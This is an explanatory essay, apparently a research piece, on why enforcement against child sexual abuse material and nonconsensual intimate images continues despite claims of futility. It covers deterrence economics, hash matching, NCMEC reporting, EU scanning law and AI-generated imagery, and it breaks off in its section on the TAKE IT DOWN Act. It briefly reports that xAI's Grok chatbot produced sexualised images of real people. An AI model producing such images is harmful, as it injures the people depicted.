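# Why Some Online Harms Get Sustained Enforcement Despite Futility, and What That Means for AI Misuse

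## What does it mean to call enforcement futile?

Police, regulators, companies and charities have tried for years to keep child sexual abuse material (CSAM), nonconsensual intimate images (NCII), pirated works and spam off the internet, but none of the four has gone away. CSAM covers images, video and other depictions of the sexual abuse of children. NCII are real or synthetic sexual images of a person, shared without that person's consent.

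Enforcement effort differs a great deal between these harms. In the United States, distributing CSAM brings long prison terms, and platforms that find it must report it. Congress made publishing intimate images without consent a federal crime only in 2025. Copyright owners do much of the work of pursuing pirates themselves, and email providers do far more than courts to keep spam out of inboxes. None of this work has eliminated the harm it targets, yet it continues, so people evidently don't treat that failure as reason enough to stop.

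People now apply the same reasoning to AI. A company trains its model to refuse requests for malicious code, but some users get around the refusals, and others download a different model that refuses very little. A critic concludes that the refusals are pointless. Whether that follows depends on what "pointless" means, since the word, like "futile", can refer to several different complaints.

### Three complaints in one word

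The economist Albert Hirschman's lecture *Two Hundred Years of Reactionary Rhetoric* (1988), which grew into the book *The Rhetoric of Reaction* (1991), catalogued the arguments that opponents of reform have used since the French Revolution. His "futility thesis" is the claim that an attempt at change fails because it leaves the deep structures of society as they were, whatever happens on the surface. He distinguished it from the "perversity thesis", that a reform brings about the opposite of its aim, and the "jeopardy thesis", that a reform endangers some earlier achievement. He added that conservatives have no monopoly on these arguments and that whoever is out of power tends to use them.

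The claim that online enforcement is futile is nearly as old as the web. David Johnson and David Post's essay *Law And Borders* (1996) predicted that efforts to control electronic information across physical borders were "likely to prove futile", at least in countries that hoped to take part in global commerce.

Hirschman also distinguished the claim that a reform is futile from the claim that its costs are too high. He thought critics prefer to claim futility because weighing different kinds of costs and benefits is difficult and subjective, so it persuades fewer people than showing that the reform doesn't work. Many claims that enforcement is futile are probably cost arguments restated in this stronger form.

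Someone who calls enforcement futile may be making one of three claims, each of which needs its own evidence: that the conduct will never end, that enforcement does not reduce it, or that enforcement reduces it but its burdens outweigh the harm it prevents.

It is easy to show that the conduct will never end, but this proves little, since the same is true of burglary. It is harder to show whether enforcement reduces the conduct, because that requires a comparison with what would have happened otherwise. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) attempted this comparison for synthetic sexual images. They treated two events as a single shock: the passage of the TAKE IT DOWN Act, the 2025 federal law, and the closure at about the same time of MrDeepfakes, one of the most notorious sites for making and spreading such images. They studied three online forums where people share sexually explicit content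 and found the trade resilient. This is evidence against a quick effect from one statute and one closure, but it does not show what several years of steady enforcement would do.

Assessing the complaint that enforcement isn't worth it means weighing the staff, software and court time it uses, and the lawful material that companies take down by mistake, against the harms it prevents. Few people would put a price on some of those harms, such as the continued circulation of images of a child's abuse. Two people can therefore agree on every fact about an enforcement regime and still disagree about whether it is worth having.

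### Deterrence and its price

Gary Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, an essay that the economist first published in 1968, set out what is still the usual way of thinking about how punishment changes behaviour. Write p for the probability of punishment and f for its size in money. Then:

expected penalty = p × f

A person with a one-in-a-thousand chance of a $10,000 fine faces an expected penalty of $10. If the chance drops to one in ten thousand, the fine has to rise to $100,000 to keep the expected penalty at $10.

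Becker assumed that people offend when the expected benefit, after allowing for the penalty, beats what they could get by spending their time and resources on something else. The number of offences, O, therefore depends on p, on f and on other influences, including how attractive the legal alternatives are. But catching people costs money too, and Becker put the whole problem into one sum, the loss to society:

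L = D(O) + C(p, O) + b·p·f·O

D(O) is the net damage from the offences. C is the cost of catching and convicting offenders, which grows with the probability of punishment and the number of offences. The last term is the loss to society from punishment. There are p × O punishments, each imposes a loss of f on the offender, and b converts that into a loss to society. The multiplier b is about zero for a fine, which one party pays and another receives, and more than one for prison.

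The best policy minimizes L. Pushing p close to one and f very high could prevent nearly all offences, but beyond some point the extra police, courts and prisons cost more than the damage they avert. The best policy will therefore normally leave some crime in place, and Becker asked how many offences a society should permit, though he admitted that the question sounded strange. If that is right, the fact that some conduct will never end does not show that enforcement is futile, because it would be true even under the best policy.

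The product p × f, the probability of conviction times the severity of punishment, fully predicts the response only of people who are indifferent to risk. Becker cited estimates for seven serious crimes in the United States in which the probability of conviction usually had a larger effect than the severity of the sentence, as experienced judges had long believed. Yet raising severity is cheaper. A legislature can double a sentence with one vote, whereas doubling the chance of conviction takes police, prosecutors and judges. Becker noted that this is likely to create steady political pressure to hold spending down and compensate by harshly punishing the few people the police catch. Because online uploaders are often anonymous or abroad, p can be so small that a harsh law changes very little.

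### When uploads never fall

Suppose deterrence fails completely, and people go on uploading the same amount of unlawful material every day. Enforcement can still shrink what is there to see, because

items online = uploads per day × average days online

If users upload 1,000 items a day and each stays online for an average of 10 days, about 10,000 items are online at any moment. If moderators cut that average to 2 days, the number online eventually settles at about 2,000, even though uploads haven't changed. These are long-run averages, so the fall takes some days. Moderators remove 1,000 items a day both before the change and once the number online has settled, so someone who tracked only daily removals would see no progress and miss an 80 percent fall in the material available.

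Views matter more to most victims than the amount of harmful content online, and enforcement affects them differently because a post can spread widely in its first hours. *Audit of takedown delays across social media reveals failure to reduce exposure* (Truong, Kim and colleagues, 2025) first measured how long posts stayed up before removal. It used the 2024 entries that platforms had labelled as illegal content in the public database where the European Union's Digital Services Act requires them to log removals. Posts stayed up for an average of about 6 days on TikTok, 31 on Facebook, 87 on Instagram, 136 on Snapchat and 286 on YouTube, where copyright cases made up more than nine-tenths of the entries.

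Truong and colleagues then simulated how posts spread among some 10,000 accounts, with illegal posts arriving at a constant rate. When removal took less than nine hours on average, it cut the prevalence of illegal posts, the number of people who saw any, and total views by 95 to 100 percent. When it took a day on average, it cut views and the number of people reached by only about 60 percent. Beyond 46 days, removal made no real difference, and they call it "futile".

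So the drop from ten days to two in the example above would probably reduce what viewers see by somewhat less than the 80 percent by which it shrinks the stock. The simulation is limited because its network comes from Twitter users who posted links to news, its removal records are the platforms' own, and it gives illegal posts the same appeal as any others. Still, removal ranges from almost fully effective to worthless depending on its speed, so futility is a matter of degree.

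### Who can shorten a file's life

Intermediaries are the organisations best placed to act quickly. They are companies that stand between wrongdoer and audience, such as platforms, hosts, internet providers, search engines and payment firms. A hosting company has an address, assets and lawyers who read legal notices, while the anonymous customer who uploaded the material may be impossible to find. Becker's p, the probability of punishment, is therefore far higher for the company.

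No host can check everything its customers put online, and lawmakers have mostly been unwilling to hold hosts liable for all of it. The usual compromise is a safe harbour, a legal rule that shields an intermediary from liability for its users' acts, often on conditions. Under the US Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998, for example, a host keeps its protection against copyright claims if it removes material promptly after a valid complaint. A procedure in which a complaint obliges or induces an intermediary to remove something is called notice and takedown. Section 230 of the US Communications Decency Act of 1996 is a safe harbour without that condition, so a platform may ignore a complaint about a user's defamatory post and remain immune. It does not protect against federal criminal law or copyright claims.

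Even where a duty to remove exists, how quickly material is removed depends heavily on who complains. Moore and Clayton (2008), in *The Impact of Incentives on Notice and Take-down*, compared removal times for several kinds of material and concluded that the complainant's incentives outweighed every other factor, including the available penalties. Fraudsters' pages imitating one e-commerce company's brands on free web hosts lasted 4.3 hours on average if the company knew about them and 114.7 hours if it did not. Websites carrying CSAM, which is illegal to distribute almost everywhere, lasted about 30 days in 2007.

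Relying on motivated complainants also has a drawback, since hosts tend to take them at their word. Moore and Clayton describe a 2004 Dutch experiment in which researchers posted an out-of-copyright nineteenth-century text with ten internet providers and then complained that it infringed copyright. Seven providers took it down.

Platforms that rely on complaints can't act until somebody has seen the material and reported it. Most large platforms report acting within a day of a notice, and Truong and colleagues infer that much of the long delay in their data comes before anyone has spotted the post. The main way to shorten that delay is hash matching, which finds copies of known files by comparing short digital fingerprints called hashes.

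An exact hash changes completely if a single pixel changes, so cropping a picture defeats it. Platforms therefore use perceptual hashes, which stay similar when pictures look similar. *Overview of Perceptual Hashing Technology* (2022), from the British communications regulator Ofcom, describes a simplified method. Software turns the picture grey, shrinks it and divides it into a five-by-five grid. It gives each square a 1 if the square is brighter than the average and a 0 if it is darker, and the 25 digits in a row are the hash.

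To check an upload, the platform computes its hash and searches a database of hashes from images reviewers have already identified as unlawful. If the distance between two hashes is below the platform's threshold, the platform treats them as a match. A looser threshold catches more altered copies but also wrongly flags more innocent pictures. PhotoDNA, the best-known system for CSAM, uses perceptual hashes. Its developer, Microsoft, says nobody can reconstruct an image from its hash, so companies can check uploads against the list without keeping the pictures.

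Checking uploads against a list of hashes cuts the time a listed file spends online to almost nothing, but it does not stop a file that nobody has yet hashed. *CaseLinker* (2026), a paper on software for analysing reports of internet crimes against children, treats this as a basic limit of PhotoDNA and similar tools. The limit matters more as image generators spread. Ofcom's *Statement* (2026) recommends that certain services use hash matching against intimate image abuse, but Biometric Update's coverage, *UK regulator backs automated systems to detect explicit deepfakes*, notes that platforms still struggle with the variety of synthetic pictures that AI tools can produce.

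Hash matching also needs a place to run, such as a platform that most people use. This kind of platform is a chokepoint, meaning a step that most offenders must pass through and that a few identifiable organisations control. A payment network can also be a chokepoint if sellers of illegal goods have no other practical way to collect money.

The idea distinguishes between hosted and open-weight models. A hosted model runs on its provider's computers, so the provider can see every user's requests and refuse them. With an open-weight model, anyone with enough hardware can download the trained parameters (the weights) and run the model themselves. The developer then no longer sees what they ask.

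### Lasting, and looking as if it works

An enforcement regime is the set of laws, organisations, technical tools and budgets used to police one kind of harm. It can last without working well, or work for a while and then end. Enforcement is sustained if it keeps its legal force and resources for years, even after visible setbacks.

Legal force can disappear suddenly. In 2020 the French parliament passed the Loi Avia, which gave platforms 24 hours to remove obviously illegal content, but the Constitutional Council struck down the deadline as a threat to free expression. Money and staff are easier to overlook. As Becker pointed out, severe penalties are cheap, so a harsh law can sit on the books with hardly anyone to apply it. Budgets and headcounts are therefore better evidence of commitment than maximum sentences. An enforcement regime that has never had a setback has not shown that it can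 survive one. The Internet Watch Foundation, the British hotline for CSAM, found in 2006 that a website dating from 1999 was still up after 20 separate reports to the authorities, and the hotline kept reporting sites after that.

The figures most often quoted about online harms are counts of reports, which can rise because there is more crime or because companies look harder for it. In *Putting the Count Back Into Accountability*, Grimm (2024) studied 25 years of reports to the CyberTipline, the American clearinghouse where internet companies report child sexual exploitation. Growth over the previous decade was linear and largely tracked the number of social media accounts, though politicians and newspapers had described an explosion. This correlation cannot show how much abuse there is, but it makes the rise look much less like a sudden collapse of control.

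Falling or very low counts are also hard to interpret, because American law requires companies to report the CSAM they become aware of but not to look for it. Meta, which owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, has filed more than 84 percent of all CyberTipline reports every year since 2019. Apple filed 267 in 2023, and the organisation behind the largest server on Mastodon, a decentralised social network, filed 16.

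## Why does enforcement against child sexual abuse material continue as the volume grows?

The CyberTipline received 21.3 million reports in 2025, containing 61.8 million images, videos and other files, according to the *2025 CyberTipline Report* from the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC). NCMEC is an American nonprofit that has run the tip line since 1998 with support from the Justice Department. The total was about 36 million in 2023 but fell the next year, partly because NCMEC began letting companies bundle reports about the same viral file. Other counts are still rising. The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF) confirmed CSAM in 312,030 reports in 2025, 7 percent more than the year before, according to its *EU Failure on Child Safety*.

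The people who do this work seem to judge it by how many children they find and files they remove, rather than by whether the total volume falls. One child's pictures have turned up more than 1.4 million times in files sent to NCMEC over 20 years. IWF argues that blocking is worthwhile even if offenders move elsewhere, because every barrier spares some victims further exposure. Judging the work this way makes people less likely to give up as the volume grows, but it also makes enforcement hard to evaluate.

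### From a matched file to a detective

Suppose a man in Ohio uploads a picture to a cloud storage service that runs PhotoDNA, which Microsoft developed in 2009 with the computer scientist Hany Farid. PhotoDNA works much like the simplified method Ofcom describes, but it records how brightness changes within each square of the grid, not just whether the square is light or dark, so it produces 144 numbers instead of 25. The service compares those numbers with a list of hashes of known CSAM. NCMEC's own list held more than 12.1 million hashes at the end of 2025, and its analysts review a file at least three times before adding it, but only 78 companies use the list.

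If the numbers match, the company removes the file, usually closes the account, and sends NCMEC a report. A good report includes the file, the account's email address and the internet address the man uploaded it from. Some companies have an employee look at the picture first, while others report the match without looking, and this difference matters in court.

NCMEC's software then checks the file against 77.1 million files that its analysts have already labelled with notes on the children's ages and signs of violence. This spares staff from looking at the same abuse again. It also draws attention to pictures that nobody there has seen before, which may mean that a child is still in danger. In 2025 NCMEC flagged more than 53,000 reports to police as urgent. It classes a report as a "referral" if it holds enough for police to act on, and as "informational" if it holds too little or concerns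 an image that many people have already reported. That year it counted more than 18.8 million referrals and 4.5 million informational reports. Together these exceed the total of 21.3 million reports, so the categories evidently overlap or NCMEC counts them on different bases.

The Ohio report goes to one of 61 Internet Crimes Against Children task forces, networks of local, state and federal police. A detective decides whether the picture is illegal, uses a subpoena to get the subscriber's name from the internet provider, and asks a judge for a warrant to search the home. Often nobody knows until the search whether the man had collected old pictures or was abusing a child in the house.

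About 1.9 million reports in 2025 each pointed to a particular US state. Spread evenly, they would give each task force about 31,000 a year, or 85 a day.

In April 2024 researchers at the Stanford Internet Observatory described what this load did to police. Officers often couldn't tell urgent reports from the rest. A report that would lead to a child in danger could look identical to one that would lead to someone who had shared a picture once. Companies left out useful details, including whether a file was a viral meme, and NCMEC had trouble hiring engineers to improve its software. The researchers collected estimates that 5 to 8 percent of reports led to an arrest in the United States.

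Some of this has changed. The REPORT Act, which became law in May 2024, makes companies preserve the contents of a report for a year, up from 90 days, so the evidence is less likely to be gone by the time investigators need it. NCMEC now names companies whose reports often fail to show where an offence happened. Its list for 2025 included Zoom, Grindr, Amazon AI Services and X.AI, whose Grok chatbot produced sexualised images of real people. NCMEC saw significant improvement from the last three in early 2026. Still, more than a tenth of all industry reports in 2025 did not show where the offence happened.

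The REPORT Act also increased the number of reports, because it requires companies to report the online enticement and sex trafficking of children as well as CSAM. Platforms filed 8,480 reports about child sex trafficking in 2023 and 105,877 in 2025, according to NCMEC's *The Work Never Stops* (2026). NCMEC attributes the rise to the new requirement and thinks the 2025 figure is more accurate.

Reports about AI are the clearest example of a misleading count. NCMEC received 4,700 reports connected with generative AI in 2023, 67,000 in 2024 and 1.5 million in 2025. But Amazon AI Services filed 1.1 million of the 2025 reports after detecting possible CSAM in data for training AI models, and NCMEC found nothing actionable in them. The reports concerned files in a dataset and included no information about offenders or victims, so police had no suspect to pursue. Such reports could still help if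 they stated where the company found each file, because NCMEC could then ask the host to remove it. Without Amazon's reports, the 2025 total is around 400,000, still several times the 2024 figure.

### Why the law requires reports but not searches

Federal law makes it a crime to knowingly possess CSAM, as well as to make or distribute it. The Supreme Court ruled in 1969 that a state could not punish a person for having ordinary obscene material at home, but in *Osborne v. Ohio* (1990) it refused to extend that protection to CSAM, partly because punishing possession could shrink the market for abuse. The ban on possession makes automated matching much easier to defend. No licence or consent makes a copy of a known abuse picture lawful for an ordinary user, so a platform with a correct match seldom needs to know the context. By contrast, a film can be lawful on one site and pirated on another,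 depending on who holds the licence.

Section 2258A of Title 18 of the US Code requires providers to report CSAM, but states that it does not require them to monitor their users or search for the material. A large provider that knowingly and wilfully fails to report faces a fine of up to $850,000 for a first violation.

The reason is the Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution, which prohibits unreasonable searches and generally requires police to get a warrant before they search someone's files. It doesn't bind private companies, so Google may scan its own servers and hand over what it finds, and prosecutors may use it. If Congress ordered Google to scan, a defendant could argue that Google was acting as an agent of the state and had carried out millions of searches without a warrant. A court that agreed could exclude the pictures, which are usually most of the prosecution's evidence.

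Courts already enforce the boundary between private and government searches. In 1984 the Supreme Court held that officers may repeat a private party's search without a warrant but may not go beyond it. In *United States v. Ackerman* (2016), a federal appeals court treated NCMEC as part of the government. AOL's filter had matched one email attachment to known abuse material, and the court held that NCMEC went beyond AOL's search when it opened the email and three other attachments. In *United States v. Wilson* (2021), another appeals court held that police needed a warrant to open files that Google's software had matched but no Google employee had viewed. Other appeals courts have allowed police to open matched files without a warrant. So in some states a detective can open a file immediately if a moderator has viewed it, but needs a warrant if only software has flagged it.

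The settlement with Aylo, the owner of Pornhub, strained the principle that platforms search voluntarily. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and Utah's consumer protection agency accused Aylo of hosting thousands of pieces of CSAM and nonconsensual intimate imagery while claiming to ban them. In September 2025 a federal judge approved an order in which Aylo agreed to prevent and remove such material. Aylo paid $5 million and will owe $10 million more if it breaks the terms. The legal scholar Riana Pfefferkorn, in Techdirt's *The Trump FTC's War On Porn* (2025), argued that the order would help offenders escape conviction, because Aylo would now be searching under government orders and defendants could challenge whatever it found.

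The principle is sound, but it may apply only weakly to Aylo. The Fourth Amendment protects what a person reasonably expects to keep private, and someone who uploads a video to a public pornography site has a weak claim to privacy. Aylo also has commercial reasons to scan, since Visa and Mastercard stopped processing payments for Pornhub in December 2020 over this problem. And courts sometimes admit evidence that police gathered in good faith under rules they reasonably believed valid. The danger would be much greater if an agency imposed a similar order on an email or cloud storage company, where users do expect privacy and a large share of matches could be at stake. Prosecutors would then have to defend the searches in many cases.

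Because scanning is voluntary, enforcement depends on a few companies being willing to do it. More than 2,000 companies have registered to report to NCMEC, but just over 300 did so in 2025, and five of them sent more than three-quarters of the reports. The companies pay for the scanning, while charities and governments pay for most of the work that follows.

### Two gaps in European law

Companies in the EU have twice lost the legal basis for voluntarily scanning messages for child sexual abuse material. In December 2020 an expansion of the EU's telecoms rules brought messaging apps under the ePrivacy Directive, which forbids companies to monitor messages without their users' consent. Facebook stopped scanning private messages in the EU, while Google, Microsoft and some others said they would continue. Reports to NCMEC about accounts in the EU fell by 58 percent in 18 weeks. In 2021 the EU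 adopted a temporary exemption that let services scan voluntarily, and in 2024 it extended the exemption.

In March 2026 the European Parliament voted against extending the derogation again. The IWF had warned in *EU failure on temporary derogation puts children at risk* (2026) that companies might dismantle their systems, citing the 58 percent fall. Germany's federal police, the BKA, predicted a drastic drop in tips. The derogation lapsed on 3 April.

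This time the large firms kept scanning. Google, Meta, Microsoft and Snap had announced that they would, and they relied on other legal grounds, such as the Digital Services Act and their own terms of service. In June, Andre Meister of the German digital rights site netzpolitik.org published monthly figures he had obtained from the BKA (*Weiterhin massenhaft Hinweise auf Kindesmissbrauch*, 2026). The BKA was still receiving more than 10,000 tips a month from NCMEC. The number had dipped slightly, but it often fluctuates, and the BKA could not establish a concrete link with the lapse.

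The comparison suggests that the number of reports depends on the decisions of a handful of companies, and that the law matters mainly by influencing those decisions. The company that sent most of the reports stopped scanning messages in 2020 but kept scanning in 2026. However, the German figures cover one country and less than three months, and the firms may have kept scanning because they expected politicians to restore the derogation soon. Smaller services with less money for lawyers may have behaved differently. Even so, the 2026 evidence doesn't support the prediction of a collapse, and IWF's campaign for a permanent law still relies on the number from 2020.

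Neither gap shows how much abuse took place. The IWF interprets falling reports as a sign of less detection, not less crime. Steady reports don't show the amount of abuse either.

The EU restored the derogation on 31 July 2026, and it now runs until 3 April 2028. It does not cover end-to-end encrypted apps such as WhatsApp and Signal (Euronews, *EU temporarily extends controversial chat-scanning regime until 2028*, 2026). Only the sender and the recipient can read a message on these apps, so the company that carries it cannot compare its contents with a list.

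### The dispute over private messages

The derogation is a stopgap for the Child Sexual Abuse Regulation, a permanent law that the European Commission proposed in May 2022 and that opponents call "chat control". Its first draft would have allowed orders to scan encrypted messages. Parliament rejected that provision, and the national governments eventually did too.

The Council and Parliament are now arguing over who may be searched. The Council, which represents the governments, wants to make voluntary scanning of all users permanent. Parliament opposes this and would instead allow mandatory searches of particular users, with a judge's approval and only for known material, according to Tomas Rudl's *EU-Rat will für mehr Überwachung offenbar tricksen* (2026). The sixth round of top-level talks ended in late September without a deal on private chats, according to Rudl's *EU-Staaten und Parlament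 weiter uneins* (2026).

The next round is due on 8 December 2026, and on 2 December the two sides still disagreed on the main points. Ireland, which chairs the Council, had proposed dropping the explicit protection for encrypted messages from the rules on voluntary scanning, according to a leaked document discussed in Reuter (2026), *Zivilgesellschaft warnt vor Ausweitung der Überwachung*. A possible package would combine voluntary scanning with broader search orders. Konstantin Macher of the German group Digitale Gesellschaft objected that adopting both can't settle the choice between mass surveillance and targeted measures. The IWF, by contrast, was pressing Ireland to reach agreement without delay, as O’Keeffe (2026) reported in *Child abuse campaigners call on Ireland to finalise EU law*.

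American law keeps scanning voluntary because a compelled search would need a warrant, whereas the German Bar Association objects to voluntary scanning because it lets companies search people without suspicion or a judge's review. Its president, Stefan von Raumer, said that mass surveillance doesn't become lawful just because the provider chose to do it. Nearly 600 security and privacy scientists have signed a letter against indiscriminate scanning, according to Breyer (2026), *EU Governments to Greenlight Chat Control 2.0 Mass Scanning mandate*, published on the site of a former member of the European Parliament who campaigns against the law.

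Errors are a large part of the privacy objection, and their size depends on what the software is looking for. Take some invented numbers. A service carries 1 billion pictures a day, and 10,000 of them are CSAM. The software catches 9,000 of those 10,000, and the question is how many innocent pictures it flags as well:

share of flags that are correct = correct flags ÷ (correct flags + false flags)

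Suppose a service scans a billion pictures, and 10,000 of them show child sexual abuse. If all 10,000 are known files and matching wrongly flags one innocent picture in a million, the service gets about 1,000 false flags, and about 90 percent of its flags are correct. If the 10,000 are new pictures, the service has to use a classifier, a program that has learned to guess what a picture shows. A classifier that wrongly flags one innocent picture in a thousand produces about a million false flags, and fewer than 1 percent of all flags are correct. The service can reduce false flags by raising the classifier's threshold or looking for other signs of abuse on the account, but it will then miss more abusive pictures. This is why it matters that Parliament would limit searches to known material.

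Error rates for the whole system are hard to find. About half of the tips that the BKA receives from NCMEC concern nothing criminal under German law, so police receive hundreds of reports a day about lawful conduct. That share isn't the software's error rate, because American and German law differ and some reports come from people. Better figures may be available from February 2027, when companies that scan under the derogation must start publishing their hits, error rates and false positives, according to *Chat Control 2* (Alexandersson, 2026), a post on a Swedish site that opposes the law.

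IWF answers that matching isn't surveillance in the ordinary sense, because the software compares fingerprints and nobody reads a message unless it is flagged. For encrypted apps, IWF proposes "upload prevention", a check for known material before the app encrypts and sends a picture, and it argues that this leaves encryption untouched. The German lawyers are worried about essentially the same step, which they call client-side scanning. The encryption does still work, but software inspects the picture first. The two sides disagree about whether users can trust the list of known material to contain only CSAM. IWF stresses that trusted organisations maintain the list and that the law would bar any other use, while critics doubt that this restriction would last.

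Supporters and opponents of EU legislation both cite public opinion. IWF cites a 2025 survey of more than 6,000 adults in Germany, Italy and Poland, in which 88 percent wanted their governments to back an EU law protecting children from online sexual abuse. Alexandersson's site reports that eight in ten Swedes oppose chat control. People's answers probably depend on whether the question mentions children or private messages.

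### Pictures with no earlier copy

A new AI-generated image is not on any hash list. Once an analyst has found and confirmed it, platforms can catch copies of it as they do with other known images. But an offender can generate another in seconds, while adding one hash to NCMEC's list takes at least three reviews.

IWF found 8,029 AI-generated images and videos in 2025 that were criminal under British law, according to its *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material (CSAM)*. The number of videos rose from 13 in 2024 to 3,443 in 2025, and 65 percent of the AI videos from those two years fell into the most severe legal category. In the first half of 2026 IWF found 6,310 AI images, compared with about 4,500 in all of 2025, according to Pandey's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%* (2026). IWF cautions that its totals depend on where its analysts look and what the public reports. Only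 491 of the 312,030 reports that IWF confirmed in 2025 contained realistic AI imagery, or about one in 640, though a single report can contain many files.

Synthetic images cause problems beyond matching. IWF's analysts find that many look identical to photographs, so detectives may spend weeks searching for a child who doesn't exist, or may wrongly dismiss a real one. Labels would help, but companies rarely supply them. NCMEC's *Generative AI (GAI)* reports that its staff identified more than 158,000 files as AI-generated between January 2023 and December 2025, while the companies that reported material flagged just over 11,000. Synthetic images also often involve a real child. NCMEC counts more than 275 identified victims of AI-generated CSAM in 2024 and 2025, and many of the offenders were people in the child's life.

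AI companies can also see some offences that platforms never could. NCMEC's 2025 reports include more than 145,000 about users who used AI tools to alter or otherwise work on CSAM files, and 30,000 about users who uploaded a file and typed a prompt to generate more. A provider that runs its own model can match uploads against known files even when the output is new, but this doesn't work when the model runs on the offender's own computer.

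The law on synthetic images is less settled than the law on photographs. In *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition* (2002), the US Supreme Court struck down a ban on sexual images that only appear to show children, because they can be made without involving a child. Congress responded in 2003 with a law against obscene depictions of child abuse, including drawings and computer images. Sexually explicit images that use an identifiable child's face count as CSAM whether or not they are obscene. In 2025, a federal judge in Wisconsin dismissed a charge of privately possessing obscene AI-generated images of children, relying on the 1969 ruling that protects possessing obscenity at home, but let the production and distribution charges proceed. The government appealed the dismissal. If other courts follow that judge, the rule that every copy is contraband won't apply to wholly synthetic images.

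British law treats realistic computer-made images much like photographs and covers cartoons and drawings separately. The government has also moved against tools for making CSAM, including AI models made to generate it. In the EU, synthetic CSAM is not a crime in every member state, and a proposed directive would make it a crime in all of them.

### Does it find children or deter offenders?

The evidence that enforcement finds victims is good. Interpol credits its image database, which lets investigators in different countries compare the backgrounds and details of pictures, with helping to identify tens of thousands of children. Many cases began with a company's report. The value of these results doesn't depend on the total amount of CSAM, since a child is better off when police remove them from an abuser. The figures can't show how many of those children someone would have found anyway,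 or whether police would find more if they spent the same money on undercover work instead of sorting millions of tips.

There is also reasonable evidence that enforcement removes material. NCMEC sent more than 172,000 removal notices in 2025, and the average image or video came down in 2.6 days. The websites that Moore and Clayton studied in 2007 lasted about 30 days. The two figures measure different things, but the rough comparison suggests that exposure has become shorter. Repeats remain common. NCMEC counted as unique only 48 percent of the 29.4 million images and 28 percent of the 26.3 million videos that companies reported in 2025. Much of the daily work therefore consists of catching files that companies have caught before, which matching makes easy.

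There is less evidence that enforcement reduces offending. The researcher Chad Steel found in 2015 that web searches for CSAM fell by 67 percent in the year after Google and Microsoft began blocking results and showing warnings. Some people probably stopped looking, but others may have moved to places where searches weren't counted. Whether they stopped or moved matters a great deal for committed offenders, who can turn to encrypted apps and hidden sites, but less for casual searchers who never gain access to the material.

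Counts of reports can't show whether enforcement reduces the sharing of CSAM, because they change with company policy, and surveys of offenders rely on people admitting to a serious crime. The European gaps came close to an experiment, but the 58 percent fall in 2020 was in what companies detected, and nobody has a matching figure for how many people shared CSAM in those 18 weeks.

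## Why did enforcement against nonconsensual intimate images start late and then speed up?

Unlike known CSAM files, an intimate picture of an adult can be lawful in one post and abusive in another. A woman may sell a photograph on her own subscription page, and her former partner may post the same photograph to humiliate her. Nothing in the file shows whether she agreed to its being posted. A platform that bans all nudity doesn't need to determine consent, but X (formerly Twitter) and pornography sites allow consensual adult content.

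American law gave platforms little reason to find out whether an image had been shared without consent. Section 230 shielded them here too, and until 2025 no federal law required them to take NCII down, so they could refuse or ignore a victim's request.

Victims were numerous but scattered. *Reporting Non-Consensual Intimate Media* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) cites an estimate that one in eight American adults has had intimate material shared without consent or been threatened with it. That would be more than 30 million people. About nine in ten victims are women. Many learn of the pictures from a friend, a stranger or a search, and then have to look at them again to report them. Their motive is as strong as any complainant's, but most are dealing with this alone and for the first time, and until recently they had nothing to threaten a platform with.

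### Laws against the poster, and a list of hashes

State legislatures acted first, with laws against people who posted the pictures. New Jersey passed one in 2004, and California followed in 2013. California's first version did not cover pictures that victims had taken themselves, such as the common case of a selfie sent to a partner, so legislators extended it the next year. By 2024, 48 states and Washington, D.C. had laws on the subject. Li and colleagues point out that state police have trouble reaching an offender who lives elsewhere, and that punishing him does not take the picture down.

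The best-known removal tool was voluntary. The British charity SWGfL launched StopNCII in December 2021 with support from Meta. An adult selects the pictures on her own phone or computer, and software there computes a hash of each one. StopNCII receives only the hashes, so she never has to show the pictures to a stranger. Participating companies, including Facebook, Instagram and TikTok, compare uploads with the hashes and act on matches that break their rules.

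This solves much of the consent problem, because the person in the picture can report that she didn't consent, which can't be determined from the file. But she needs a copy of the picture to hash, and she won't have one if a partner filmed her secretly or a stranger made a fake that she has never seen. The system also doesn't work on sites that don't take part, and Li and colleagues note that it can miss edited copies.

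### One picture, two complaint forms

In 2024, before the federal law existed, Li and colleagues ran an experiment on X that shows how much the legal basis of a complaint can matter. They generated nude images of five nonexistent women and used facial recognition and reverse image searches to check that none resembled a real person. Ten new accounts each posted all five images, for a total of 50 posts. The researchers then reported 25 posts through X's copyright form and 25 through its form for nonconsensual nudity. The core of the messages was nearly identical. Both said that the writer did not consent and asked X to remove the photo immediately, but the copyright report said that she owned the copyright to the photo, while the nudity report said that it was a photo of her.

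X removed all 25 pictures in the copyright group within 25 hours, taking about 20 hours on average. It removed none of the 25 in the nudity group during the three weeks the researchers watched. X also temporarily suspended all five accounts behind the copyright posts. The other five accounts received no notice, although X's own policy called for immediately and permanently suspending people who post nonconsensual intimate images.

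X's rules prohibited both kinds of post, but only the copyright complaints put its safe harbour at risk. The experiment was small and covered one platform, whose new owner had shifted its priorities towards free speech. The posts averaged about eight views each, and X may react faster to a picture that thousands of people are viewing. The copyright form also required more information, including a street address and a link to the original, which may have made those reports look more serious. These differences seem unlikely to explain a gap of 25 to 0.

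Copyright is still a poor tool for victims. It normally belongs to whoever took the photograph, so a woman can use it against someone who posts her selfie but not against a partner who took the picture himself. X also passes the complainant's name and street address to the person who posted the image, which she may badly want to avoid.

A legal duty also achieves less outside the big platforms. *A Law of One's Own* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) found that within 48 hours, website hosts removed only 4 percent of the links reported in copyright notices about intimate images. Victims with no commercial interest in the pictures most often reported small websites. Google removed more than half of the links in such requests from its search results within the same period.

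### The TAKE IT DOWN Act

The House passed the TAKE IT DOWN Act in April 2025 with only two votes against, and President Trump signed it on 19 May. The criminal part took effect at once and covers both real images and "digital forgeries". For forgeries, it is a crime to publish a sexually explicit depiction of an identifiable adult without that person's consent if the depiction is not a matter of public concern and the poster intends or causes harm, according to the Justice Department's *United States Seizes Domain Names Publishing Nude Digital Forgeries of Famous Women*. Offenders face up to two years in prison for each publication and up to 18 months for each threat, with longer terms when the victim is a child, according to *Feds Convict First Person for Crimes Under 'Take It Down' Act* in Daily Citizen, which is published by the Christian advocacy group Focus on the Family.

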